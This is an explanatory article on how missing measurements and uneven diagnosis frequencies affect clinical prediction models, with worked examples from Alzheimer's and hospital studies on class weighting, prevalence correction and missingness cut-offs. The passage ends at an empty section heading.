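# Missing features and shifting class balance in medical prediction models

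## How missing measurements and uneven diagnoses affect a prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will develop it later. Some models are regression equations with a handful of inputs, while others are neural networks that take in scans or heart tracings. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a logistic regression that estimates the risk that a patient will need a permanent stoma after surgery for colon cancer, and a deep-learning model that estimates the chance of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a recording in which the heart beats normally. Doctors use these estimates to make decisions such as whether to operate or order another test.

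Researchers train these models on past patients' records, many of which lack some measurements. Some diagnoses are also much more common than others (class imbalance), and their proportions can change from one follow-up visit to the next. Either problem can push a model toward giving everyone the most common diagnosis, and its accuracy can still be respectable. Much of the research concerns Alzheimer's disease, where a model usually has to distinguish between people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia), and dementia.

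### What a visit-by-visit dataset looks like

Much of this work uses data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that repeatedly tests and scans the same volunteers. Moghaddami, Schubring and Siadat (2025), in *Transformer Model for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction Using Longitudinal Visit Sequences*, used a version of this data from the TADPOLE forecasting challenge, with 1,677 participants and visits at least six months apart. Each row is one visit by one person. The 23 features they kept include the diagnosis, scores on memory and thinking tests, brain volumes from MRI, PET scan readings and proteins in the spinal fluid. The model receives a person's earlier visits in order and predicts the diagnosis at the next one.

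Many values in the table are missing because people skip appointments, come at odd intervals or leave the study. About 30% of the rows lack a diagnosis, and most of the cognitive tests are missing at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the same rows lack all of them. The volume of the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, is missing from 47% of rows, tau protein in the spinal fluid from 81%, and a PET scan for amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's, from 83%. Invasiveness explains part of the difference, since a spinal-fluid sample requires a needle in the lower back, while a memory test takes only a few minutes on paper.

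Moghaddami and colleagues removed people with a single visit, everyone whose diagnosis had ever improved, and every visit without a diagnosis. They then imputed the remaining missing values using the predictions of a small recurrent neural network. Excluding people who improved makes the forecasting problem simpler than in a memory clinic, where some patients do get better.

Hospital records take more work to turn into a table. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data for Clinical Prediction*, wanted to predict when children on ventilators could breathe on their own. They divided each child's stay into four-hour windows, with one row per window, and added the values from the two previous windows to each row. Of the original data, 18.2% was missing. An empty cell often means only that nobody took that measurement in those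 four hours, so the missing rate depends partly on the window length. Two-hour windows would have left more empty cells in the same records.

### Why a value is missing

Most of the field still classifies missing values by their cause, using a scheme based on the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work. A value is missing completely at random when the chance that it is missing is unrelated to the patient. Digitale and colleagues give the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.

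In the next case, called missing at random, the chance of a gap depends on the patient, but only through things that the dataset records. The name is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives the example of sicker patients getting more blood tests when the record also holds the measures of how sick they are. If nobody has recorded how sick they are, the values are missing not at random, which means the gaps depend on something absent from the data. Often they depend on the missing value itself. Digitale and colleagues point out that a doctor who expects a normal lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen) may not order the test. The unmeasured lactates are then lower than the measured ones, and the other columns don't fully account for the difference.

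Let M be the pattern of gaps, X_obs the recorded values and X_mis the unrecorded ones. When values are missing completely at random, P(M | X_obs, X_mis) equals P(M). When they are missing at random, it equals P(M | X_obs). When they are missing not at random, it depends on X_mis even given X_obs.

The data alone can't show why values are missing, because the values that would settle the question are the missing ones. Researchers have to argue from how the clinic works. For kidney patients on dialysis, *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials* describes "completely at random" as rarely plausible, because questionnaires go missing when patients are in hospital or too unwell to answer. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) gives indirect evidence from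 13 prediction tasks on real health data. Predictions improved when the researchers added columns marking which values they had filled in, and they took this as a sign of values missing not at random.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) shows that whether a missing value helps prediction is a separate question from which of Rubin's categories it falls into. In its example, doctors ask a patient with a head injury about blood-thinning drugs. A patient with a serious brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer makes a brain injury more likely. Missingness that carries information about the patient is called informative missingness. It can occur even when data are missing at random by Rubin's definition, because that definition lets missingness depend on the recorded outcome.

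The categories also matter less for prediction than for estimating relationships, such as how strongly a protein level is associated with dementia, which is what they were developed for. In that work, values missing not at random bias the standard methods. A flexible enough prediction model can approach the best accuracy that the recorded values and the pattern of gaps allow, whatever causes the gaps. Catoire and colleagues stress that this requires the gaps to arise in the same way when doctors use the model as when researchers built it. A change in how the gaps arise is called a missingness shift.

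The amount of missing data may affect a model's performance more than the reason it is missing. Digitale and colleagues found this pattern after building a complete version of their data from one children's intensive-care unit and deleting values under five variants of the three mechanisms, at about half, one and two times the original missing rate. But the unit took measurements every few hours, so the last recorded value was usually a decent substitute for the next. Missing values are harder to fill in for something like a spinal-fluid test that a patient has never had, because there is no earlier result to use.

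### Recall, balanced accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the usual measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. To act on this probability, surgeons need a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient goes into the high-risk group. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX put 414 of the 434 women with cancer in that group, a recall (also called sensitivity) of 95% for cancer. It put 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours in the low-risk group, a recall of 64% for the benign class.

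Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 710 of 894, or 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes, here 80%. The two are close because the classes are nearly the same size, but they diverge when one class is much larger than the others. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that classifies everyone as low risk. If 1% of patients have the disease, this model has an accuracy of 99% but a recall of zero for the disease, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

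With three diagnoses, a model that gives every patient the same label has a balanced accuracy of 33% if balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls. Moghaddami and colleagues report a "BCA" that instead averages sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without a diagnosis to whom the model does not give that label) for each diagnosis. The same model has a BCA of 50%, so the two measures are not comparable.

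Discrimination and calibration both assess a model's predicted probabilities. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 turn out to have the disease. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, which is very good, but the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted, so its risks were too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

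Accuracy and balanced accuracy can favour a model with wrong probabilities over one with correct probabilities, except at particular thresholds. Recall is still the quickest way to see which diagnosis a model is missing, provided someone also checks the probabilities.

### The pull toward the commonest diagnosis

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, 750 with mild impairment and 250 with dementia. A biomarker is positive in 80% of those with dementia and 20% of those with mild impairment. So 200 patients with dementia test positive and 50 test negative, while 150 patients with mild impairment test positive and 600 test negative. The probability of dementia is 200/350, or 57%, among patients who test positive and 50/650, or 8%, among those who test negative. A model that picks the most likely class therefore labels the positives as dementia and the negatives as mild impairment. It classifies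 200 + 600 = 800 patients correctly, for an accuracy of 80%, and its recall for dementia is 200/250, also 80%.

If the biomarker is missing and the model has no other inputs, the best probability it can give any patient is the frequency of the class, 25% for dementia and 75% for mild impairment. If it then picks the more likely class, it labels all 1,000 patients as mildly impaired. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, but recall for dementia falls from 80% to 0%.

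Finally, suppose doctors record the biomarker in a random fifth of patients, 50 with dementia and 150 with mild impairment. In this group, the model correctly identifies 40 of the 50 dementia cases and 120 of the 150 others. The remaining 800 patients are all labeled as having mild impairment, which is correct for 600 of them. Overall accuracy is 760/1,000, or 76%, and recall for dementia is 40/250, or 16%.

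The probabilities in all three versions are perfectly calibrated. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 57%, 57% have dementia, and the same holds at 25% and 8%. With less information, the predicted probabilities are closer to the class frequencies. When they are close enough, the most common class is also the most likely one for nearly every patient.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of dementia after a test are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more common the result is in dementia than in mild impairment. Before the test the odds are 250 to 750, or 1 to 3. A positive result is four times as common in dementia, so the odds become 4 to 3 and the model's label changes from mild impairment to dementia. A result less than three times as common in dementia could not change the label. For example, a weaker biomarker might be positive in 70% of patients with dementia and 30% of the others.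 A positive result would raise the probability of dementia from 25% to 44%, but the model would still label everyone as mildly impaired, so its recall for dementia would be zero despite an AUC of 0.70.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated datasets in which 1% of patients had the event and the predictors could reach an AUC of about 0.75. Logistic regressions fitted to these datasets had a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity of 100% at a threshold of 0.5.

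Imputation does not solve the problem when the other measurements only weakly predict the missing one. Nguyen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities*, found that ADNI patients with similar clinical records can have very different MRI scans. A missing scan therefore has many plausible values, and a model trained on one filled-in value does not learn from the others. The team trained its model on several plausible values for each missing test, so that the model's confidence would reflect the remaining uncertainty. The model outperformed the competing methods on ADNI. On two outside cohorts, its discrimination was only competitive, but its calibration error was level with the lowest.

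### What class weights can and cannot do

A common response to uneven classes is a class weight, which makes errors on one class count more during training. Suppose errors on patients with dementia count four times as much in the clinic with no biomarker. The model then behaves as if the clinic had 1,000 patients with dementia instead of 250, alongside 750 with mild impairment, and gives everyone a 57% risk of dementia. The predicted label for all 1,000 actual patients changes from mild impairment to dementia. Recall for dementia rises from 0 to 100%, recall for mild impairment falls from 100% to 0, and balanced accuracy stays at 50%. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, a popular choice, makes errors on dementia count three times as much here and gives everyone a risk of exactly 50%.

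The same effect is subtler in the clinic that has a biomarker for one patient in five. A fourfold weight changes the labels of the 800 unmeasured patients to dementia but doesn't change those of the measured patients.

| Biomarker recorded in | Weight on dementia | Accuracy | Dementia recall | Mild-impairment recall | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | none | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
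| One in five, at random | none | 76% | 16% | 96% | 56% | 0.61 |
| One in five, at random | fourfold | 36% | 96% | 16% | 56% | 0.61 |
| Nobody | none | 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Nobody | fourfold | 25% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

The weight adds no information about any of the 800 unmeasured patients. It only changes the label they all receive, and it makes the calibration worse, since the model now gives each of them a 57% risk when the true risk is 25%. A paper that reported only dementia recall could still present the third row as a success.

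Class weights help when the features are informative and only the decision threshold is wrong. With the weaker biomarker, giving dementia cases three times the weight makes the model label biomarker-positive patients as having dementia, which gives a recall of 70% for both classes. Lowering the decision threshold from 50% to 25% has the same effect without distorting the predicted probabilities.

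Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found this pattern in real patients, using resampling (balancing the classes by discarding, duplicating or synthesising records) instead of weights. They fitted logistic regressions to predict ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a risk threshold of 50%, the models detected about 30% of the cancers. Either resampling or lowering the threshold to 19% raised this to between 69% and 75%. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every version, but the resampled models strongly overestimated the risk of cancer. The study tested only logistic regression, so more flexible models may or may not benefit from rebalancing.

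### When the class frequencies change

Resampling is in effect a prevalence shift, a change in the frequencies of the classes between training and use, that researchers make on purpose. Others arrive uninvited, when a model moves to a new hospital or from a study's first visit to a later one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction:

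new probability of class y ∝ old probability of class y × (new frequency of y ÷ old frequency of y)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the sum of the products to make the probabilities add up to 1. The patient with a positive biomarker had a 57% risk of dementia when a quarter of all patients had dementia. If half of all patients have it at a later visit, the dementia probability is multiplied by 0.50/0.25 = 2, and the 43% probability of mild impairment by 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. The products are 1.14 and 0.29, and dividing by their sum gives a dementia risk of 80%. If dementia had instead fallen to 10% of patients, the same positive result would mean a risk of 31%, and mild impairment would again be the more likely class. Researchers who train on artificially balanced data can apply the formula in reverse to recover the natural risks.

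The class frequencies among new patients are often unknown because nobody has diagnosed those patients yet. Saerens and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the model's own output. They correct the model's probabilities using a guess at the frequencies, average the corrected probabilities over all the new patients to get a better guess, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. On artificial data with two equally common classes in training and a 10% to 90% split in the test set, the unadjusted neural network classified 90.1% of cases correctly. Adjustment raised this to 93.6% with estimated frequencies and 94.0% with the true ones. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covered 30 medical image classification tasks and reported that ignoring shifts in class frequencies severely affected calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates.

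The correction cannot make a model better at telling classes apart, and Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* that this ability affects performance far more than mismatched class frequencies do. They trained networks to recognise 16 types of cell in colorectal cancer tissue, with class frequencies off by a factor of between 1.1 and 20. They report that how cleanly the learned features separated the cell types had 412 times as much influence on performance as the frequency mismatch. That figure exaggerates the difference because it divides one regression coefficient by another, and the two variables are on different scales. If the regression used the mismatch in raw form, raising it from 1.1 to 20 changes the performance score by less than 0.08. Cell types with a separation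 score below 0.3 consistently needed correction, while the networks classified those above 0.5 reliably without it. Raising the separation score from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the performance score by about 0.33, roughly four times the effect of the mismatch.

The formula assumes, as Saerens and colleagues state, that the distribution of measurements within each class stays the same and only the class sizes change. This is doubtful at follow-up visits, because a person diagnosed with dementia last month is probably at an earlier stage than one who entered the study with it. If the biomarker is positive in only 60% of the dementia patients at the later visit, instead of 80%, and half the patients have dementia, a positive result means a 75% risk, but the formula still gives 80%.

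## Excluding variables above a missingness cut-off

Before training a model, a research team can apply a missingness cut-off, which removes every variable missing from more than a fixed percentage of records. The rule takes one line of code and leaves a table that ordinary software can handle.

In the hypothetical clinic where doctors record the biomarker for one patient in five, its missing rate is 80%, so a cut-off of 10%, 30% or 60% would exclude it. Excluding it would reduce accuracy only from 76% to 75%, but would reduce recall for dementia from 16% to zero.

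In a real dataset, other variables would make up for some of the loss, and some sparse variables are useless anyway. Comparing the results of models fitted with and without the variable shows how much excluding it matters.

### Three hospital models from 2026

Human metapneumovirus is a common cause of chest infections in young children. In *Development and Validation of a Nomogram for Predicting Severe Respiratory Illness*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) modelled which children in hospital with the virus would become severely ill. Of their 540 patients in Hangzhou, 101 became severely ill. Most of the key variables were missing for under 1% of the children, but 25.0% lacked an erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) and 20.4% lacked a procalcitonin level, both blood tests for inflammation. The team left both tests out of the regression because of their "relatively high proportions of missing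 data", without stating a cut-off.

Among the children who had the tests, median procalcitonin was 0.21 ng/mL in severe cases and 0.11 in the others, and median ESR was 13.8 mm/h in severe cases and 10.5 in the others. These differences don't prove that either test would have improved the model. C-reactive protein, another marker of inflammation, also differed between the groups but dropped out of the final model, possibly because the neutrophil count provided much of the same information. Procalcitonin might have dropped out too. But Yang and colleagues also suggest that, in children with no other illness or infection, predictive value may shift away from conventional inflammatory markers, and two of those markers, procalcitonin and ESR, never entered the regression.

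Doctors had also ordered the tests slightly more often for the sicker children. About 82% of the severe cases had an ESR result, compared with 73% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that a missing result was a weak sign of milder illness, which a missing-value indicator could have captured. The final model had room for improvement, with an AUC of 0.743 and 46 of the 101 severe cases in its high-risk group.

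In *Development and multicenter validation of a machine learning model*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out a more formal rule for handling missing data when predicting cardiac arrest after surgery in patients aged 65 or over. For variables with a missing rate under 5%, they dropped the patients who lacked a value. Between 5% and 15%, they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and pools the results. They deleted variables with more than 30% missing as "insufficiently reliable". They give no rule for variables between 15% and 30%.

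It is unclear whether the rule deleted any variables. All 41 variables that the team lists as collected also appear in its regression table. Either no variable exceeded the limit, or the team deleted those that did before drawing up the list. The study included only patients with complete records from around the time of surgery, which would have kept the missing rates low.

Even a direct test of the rule would have been hard to interpret, because only 77 of the 7,327 patients had a cardiac arrest and only 13 of those were in the internal validation set. Missing one more arrest in that set would lower recall by almost 8 percentage points. The chosen model had an AUC of 0.960 there, but averaged 0.89 in cross-validation, where the team repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the training patients and tested on the rest. With so few arrests, random variation could easily hide the effect of one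 modestly useful variable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the highest of the three limits in *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures*. They studied 6,586 stroke patients in American intensive-care units, 493 of whom had a recorded seizure. They excluded variables missing in more than 60% of patients, judging that these could not be imputed reliably. They used multiple imputation for variables missing in 20% to 60% of patients, and filled smaller gaps with the median or the most common value. The main text does not name the excluded variables.

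Zhang and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, refitting the model on patients with complete records. Its AUC was 0.70, almost the same as before. This checks how they imputed the variables they kept, but not the effect of deleting the others, which were absent from both versions. The final model uses age, temperature, a history of high blood pressure, a red-blood-cell measure and a score for level of consciousness. At a risk threshold of 10%, its recall for seizures is 37%. The database had no brain-wave recordings or details of the stroke damage, so some of the most relevant information would have been missing at any cut-off.

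### A planned test that ran out of patients

Alavifard, Meier and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation and validation of a model predicting the likelihood of vaginal birth*, planned to measure what they lost by applying their missingness cut-off. They studied 1,123 induced labours at a Toronto hospital, 290 of which ended in a caesarean. They chose 16 candidate predictors from earlier research and expert opinion, then deleted those with more than 10% of values missing.

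This removed four findings from the examination before labour: the firmness of the cervix (missing for 49% of women), its position (47%), how far the baby had descended (47%) and how much the cervix had thinned (23%). These four and dilation, which was missing for 8.4% and was kept, make up the Bishop score, which doctors commonly use to judge whether an induction will work.

The gaps arose because doctors often described a cervix that was not ready for labour as "long and closed". To a colleague, that phrase implies that the cervix is thick, usually firm and far back, and that the baby is still high. So the gaps probably cluster among women whose cervix was least ready, and a researcher who knew the shorthand could have filled in many of them. A cut-off treats these gaps the same as gaps that carry no information.

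As a test, the team planned to fit a second model with all 16 predictors, using only women with complete records. Only 257 qualified, and 49 of them had a caesarean. The team had designed the study to include ten caesareans for each of the model's 29 parameters (the numbers it estimates from the data), and 49 would have given fewer than two. They abandoned the test because they feared overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of one sample instead of patterns that hold in new patients. They describe the loss of the four variables as "a major limitation that could compromise the model".

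The loss may have been small, since the model had an AUC of 0.81 without the four findings (0.77 in cross-validation), and Alavifard and colleagues cite research in which the Bishop score predicted poorly. They still think that thinning and descent might matter. Restricting the test to complete records also wasted more data than any other way of running it. For dilation, the team had imputed the missing values, taking into account that the missing rate varied with the method of induction, from 2.1% to 13.2%. Doing something similar for the other four findings would have kept all 1,123 women, though nearly half the values were missing for three of those findings.

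| Model | Cut-off | Variables deleted | Test of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: severe metapneumovirus | None stated | ESR (25.0% missing), procalcitonin (20.4%) | None |
| Chen and colleagues: cardiac arrest | 30% | None named | None |
| Zhang and colleagues: seizures after stroke | 60% | Not named in the main text | None; the complete-record check covers imputation only |
| Alavifard and colleagues: induced labour | 10% | Four cervical and fetal findings (23% to 49%) | Planned, then abandoned |

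The limits differ so much that the same variable can be kept in one study and deleted in another. The seizure team's rule would have kept both blood tests and all four findings from the labour study. The cardiac-arrest rule would have deleted three of those four findings and given no instruction for the fourth or for either blood test. Alavifard's team cites a methods article for its 10% limit. The 2026 teams explain why they delete sparse variables, but not why they chose 30% or 60%. Any of the three stated limits would delete the spinal-fluid tau and amyloid scans from the Alzheimer's data described earlier.

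### What surgical studies report

Many papers give readers too little information to ask these questions. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies that used machine learning to predict outcomes after surgery, from a search that ran to June 2023. Only 114 (60%) explicitly reported that data were missing. Of the 190, 22 left out patients with incomplete records and 93 imputed the missing values, 45 of them with a simple substitute such as the mean or median.

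Readers can't tell whether the other 76 studies had complete data or whether the researchers deleted incomplete columns beforehand. Only 92 of the 190 studies reported a procedure for selecting variables. A study that deleted its sparsest variables and imputed the rest, as the seizure team did, could be counted only as a study that imputed, with no record of its cut-off.

Dong and colleagues also found that only 39 studies, about a fifth, assessed calibration. So most of these models have no published evidence on whether the handling of missing data made the predicted risks too high or too low.

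### The case for exclusion

The most practical argument for excluding variables that are often missing is that doctors can't use a model without its inputs. Alavifard's team left out the baby's estimated weight partly because doctors don't always estimate it before inducing labour. Zhang's team gives the same reason for using five routine measurements. Other seizure models need scans or brain-wave recordings that may not be available on the first day in intensive care, and the team accepts a slightly lower AUC to get a model that works at any bedside.

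Whether to exclude a variable should depend on what doctors will do when they use the model, but its missing rate describes only what they did in the past. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that doctors will use only when every input is available and one that must also work when some are missing. A hospital that adopted a metapneumovirus model could decide to test procalcitonin in every admitted child. About 80% of the children in Hangzhou already had the test, so the argument that it may be unavailable at the bedside is weak there. That argument is much stronger for a test that only one patient in ten gets.

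A second argument, which has some merit, is that the imputed values would be mostly guesswork. In the 13 prediction tasks of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a variable had, on average, a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, with only 12% of the others. A correlation of 0.3 means that one variable accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. Several weakly related variables can together account for more, but often not much more.

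However, deleting the column also throws away the real measurements. The metapneumovirus team discarded 405 ESR results to avoid estimating 135, and 430 procalcitonin results to avoid estimating 110. The balance is different at a missing rate of 90%, where a team would estimate nine values for every one it kept. Even then, the 10% of patients with a result might be the ones doctors were most worried about.

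The best reason to leave variables out is a small sample. Martin and colleagues simulated models with ten predictors and an outcome that occurred in 20% of patients. They started with the minimum sample size from standard formulas, which assume complete data, and then removed values so that between 10% and 60% of patients lacked at least one. The models often overfitted, with expected calibration slopes below the target of 0.9. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. In some scenarios, models needed twice the minimum number of patients to match those built on complete data.

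A team that can't recruit more patients can reduce the number of parameters it estimates by deleting variables with many missing values. This matters more when fewer patients have the outcome. The cardiac-arrest team had 31 arrests in its training set and 41 candidate variables, so it needed to cut the list. The seizure team had 345 seizures in its training set and ended up with five predictors, so it could have included a few more. In the metapneumovirus study, adding the two blood tests would have raised the number of variables in the regression from 10 to 12 and lowered the number of severe cases per variable from about 10 to about 8.

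A variable's missing rate is also a poor guide to whether a small study should drop it. The cardiac-arrest study kept smoking and drinking history as candidates, and neither had a clear association with the outcome. Clinical knowledge would be a better basis for shortening the list. Chen and colleagues point out that their cut-off doesn't depend on the outcomes in the data, so the choice of variables can't be fitted to chance patterns in them, and the same is true of a choice based on clinical knowledge.

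### Keeping the sparse variables: a benchmark

The main direct evidence on whether variables with many missing values are worth keeping comes from Perez-Lebel's team. The researchers used four databases: a registry of major trauma cases from 20 French centres, the UK Biobank health study, intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and an American household health survey. The 13 tasks included predicting septic shock, Parkinson's disease, death after an injury and, from the household survey, income. The team trained models on samples of 2,500, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 people where the data allowed.

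The study compared 12 ways of handling missing values. Within each task, every method used the same variables and the same split of patients into training and test sets. The prediction model was always gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it.

Trees of this kind can accept missing values without imputation. Suppose a tree splits patients at a procalcitonin level of 0.5 ng/mL, sending lower values left and higher values right. The training algorithm tries sending all patients without a result left, then all of them right, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. It can also split patients with a result from those without one. A new patient who hasn't had the test follows the branch chosen in training.

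The table gives each method's average rank across all tasks and sample sizes, where 1 is the best possible rank and 12 is the worst. The last column is for methods that average the predictions of 100 models, each trained on a different random resample of the patients.

| How the model handles gaps | Alone | With missing indicators | Average of 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees accept the gaps | 4.3 | not tested | 2.8 |
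| Fill with the mean | 7.5 | 5.2 | not in the main comparison |
| Fill with the median | 9.2 | 5.5 | not tested |
| Predict from the other variables | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.9, or 2.6 with indicators |
| Copy from similar patients | 11.5 | 8.9 | not tested |

Among methods that train a single model, trees that handled missing values directly performed best. Averaging 100 models improved performance further, but with 100,000 people the two best methods took 117 and 369 days of processor time per task, compared with 1.9 days for the single-model trees. The averaging seems to explain the improvement. In an additional experiment, filling in missing values with the mean did about as well as more elaborate imputation once the team averaged 100 models and added missingness indicators.

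Ranks exaggerate the differences between methods. Most single-model methods scored within about 0.01 of their task's average, measured by AUC for yes/no outcomes such as diagnoses and by explained variation for the rest. With 2,500 people, the trees that accepted missing values beat every other single-model method at the conventional significance level, but most of those results were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only four tasks remained at 100,000 people, too few to tell the methods apart.

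For the cardiac-arrest model, the team finally chose XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees that accepts missing values and so didn't require the 30% cut-off. But the team also fitted a logistic regression and several algorithms that normally need complete tables, and it kept only variables that did well in both the regression and the machine-learning rankings. The limitations of the other methods could therefore have determined which variables reached the final model.

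### Are sparse variables as important as complete ones?

Perez-Lebel's team also tested directly whether variables with higher missing rates were less useful. They shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients and measured how much the model's score dropped. A large drop means the model relied on that variable. They repeated the shuffling ten times per variable and found no association between missing rate and importance. Even variables with more than 80% of their values missing seemed to matter as much as the others.

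This result matters to anyone planning to apply a 60% cut-off, but the variables in the benchmark were preselected from the databases. For some tasks, the researchers used lists that experts had drawn up in earlier studies. For most, they statistically tested each variable's link with the outcome on a third of the data and kept the 100 variables with the strongest links.

A sparse variable has to be unusually informative to pass such a test. If the test uses only recorded values, a variable available for one patient in ten needs a correlation with the outcome about three times as strong as a complete variable does. Many weaker sparse variables would have failed the test and been left out of the importance analysis. The result therefore shows that sparse variables that pass a screen for relevance can be as useful as complete ones, but not that the average sparse variable is worth keeping.

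Even so, it counts against using a cut-off as the first step, because the cut-off removes the informative sparse variables before anyone has screened them. The labour study deleted four findings because of their missing rates, although they had already passed a literature review and expert judgement, much like the expert-chosen variables in the benchmark. The metapneumovirus team also drew its candidates from the literature and clinical experience.

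Shuffling a variable can overstate how much a model would lose if the variable were deleted and the model refitted. If procalcitonin and C-reactive protein carry much of the same information, a model that uses both may do badly when one is shuffled, but a model trained without procalcitonin could rely on C-reactive protein and perform almost as well. Shuffling also moves the gaps along with the values, so part of a sparse variable's importance may come from whether a doctor ordered the test.

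The benchmark also has limits. Its smallest training samples had 2,500 people, more than four times as many as the metapneumovirus study and more than twice as many as the labour study. The authors note that a simple linear model may be the best choice for much smaller datasets. They measured only AUC on the diagnostic tasks, not recall or calibration.

A team can decide whether to use a cut-off, and which one, by fitting the same model to its own data at several cut-offs and with none, then comparing the models' calibration and their recall for each diagnosis in patients held out from training. The seizure model's validation set included 148 seizures, so this comparison would have been informative.

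### How much does better imputation help?

The seizure team deleted variables because it could not impute them reliably, which assumes that good predictions need good imputations. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, tested that assumption on 19 non-medical datasets with numerical outcomes. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random, filled the gaps by four methods ranging from the mean to random forests, and trained three kinds of prediction model on the completed data. Because they deleted the values themselves, they could compare each imputed value with the true one.

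Better imputations usually went with better predictions, but the effect was small when both were measured by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. An improvement of 0.1 in the R² of the imputations typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the average gain was 0.0025 or less. At a missing rate of 50%, the best imputation method had an R² about 0.3 higher on average than mean imputation, which would raise the R² of XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

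Values missing completely at random should be a favourable case for imputation. The gains were even smaller when Le Morvan and Varoquaux made a value's chance of being missing depend on the value itself.

These results weaken the argument for excluding a variable because its missing values are hard to fill in, since a flexible model can do nearly as well with a crude substitute. But a variable still contributed less to a prediction when its value was imputed than when it was observed, so missing values aren't harmless. The experiments also stopped at 50% missing, below the level at which the seizure team deleted variables, and they predicted quantities rather than a rare diagnosis.

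Imputation quality matters more for simpler models. The gains were largest for a basic neural network, the least flexible of the three models, and theory predicts that accurate imputation helps a linear model when the outcome is a linear function of the inputs. The metapneumovirus, seizure and labour models are all logistic regressions, so imputation was a greater concern for them than it would be for tree-based models. The difference may still be modest in practice. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues repeated their benchmark with linear models, filling gaps with the mean and adding missingness indicators ranked slightly ahead of predicting each missing value from the other variables.

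## Missingness as a predictor and changes in recording practice

A team that keeps variables with many missing values also has to decide whether to use which values are missing as an input to the model. This can improve predictions, for example when head-injury patients who don't answer a question about blood thinners are more likely to have a brain injury. But which values are missing also depends on how a particular clinic or study collects data, and a clinic can change its recording practices even if its patients stay the same.

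### What a missing indicator does

A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 if someone recorded it. Take a logistic regression with two predictors, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is sometimes missing and R is its indicator:

log-odds of disease = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃R

The team first replaces each missing x₁ with a substitute value, such as the average. The coefficient b₃ then raises or lowers the predicted risk for everyone whose x₁ was missing. Decision trees that accept missing values don't need a separate indicator.

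An indicator is useful even when the gaps are random. In the hypothetical clinic that tests a random fifth of its patients for the biomarker, whether a patient was tested is unrelated to the diagnosis. The model still needs the gaps marked to give a 57% risk of dementia to patients who test positive, 8% to those who test negative and 25% to the untested.

If doctors choose whom to test, a missing result can also help predict the diagnosis. Suppose they test half of the 250 patients with dementia and a tenth of the 750 with mild impairment, which is again 200 patients. Of the 125 tested patients with dementia, 100 are positive, as are 15 of the 75 with mild impairment. The risk of dementia is then 87% (100/115) after a positive test, 29% (25/85) after a negative test and 16% (125/800) without a test. A model that uses this pattern has a recall for dementia of 40%, compared with 16% when testing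 is random.

### ITU-DESC, a score that hides the gaps

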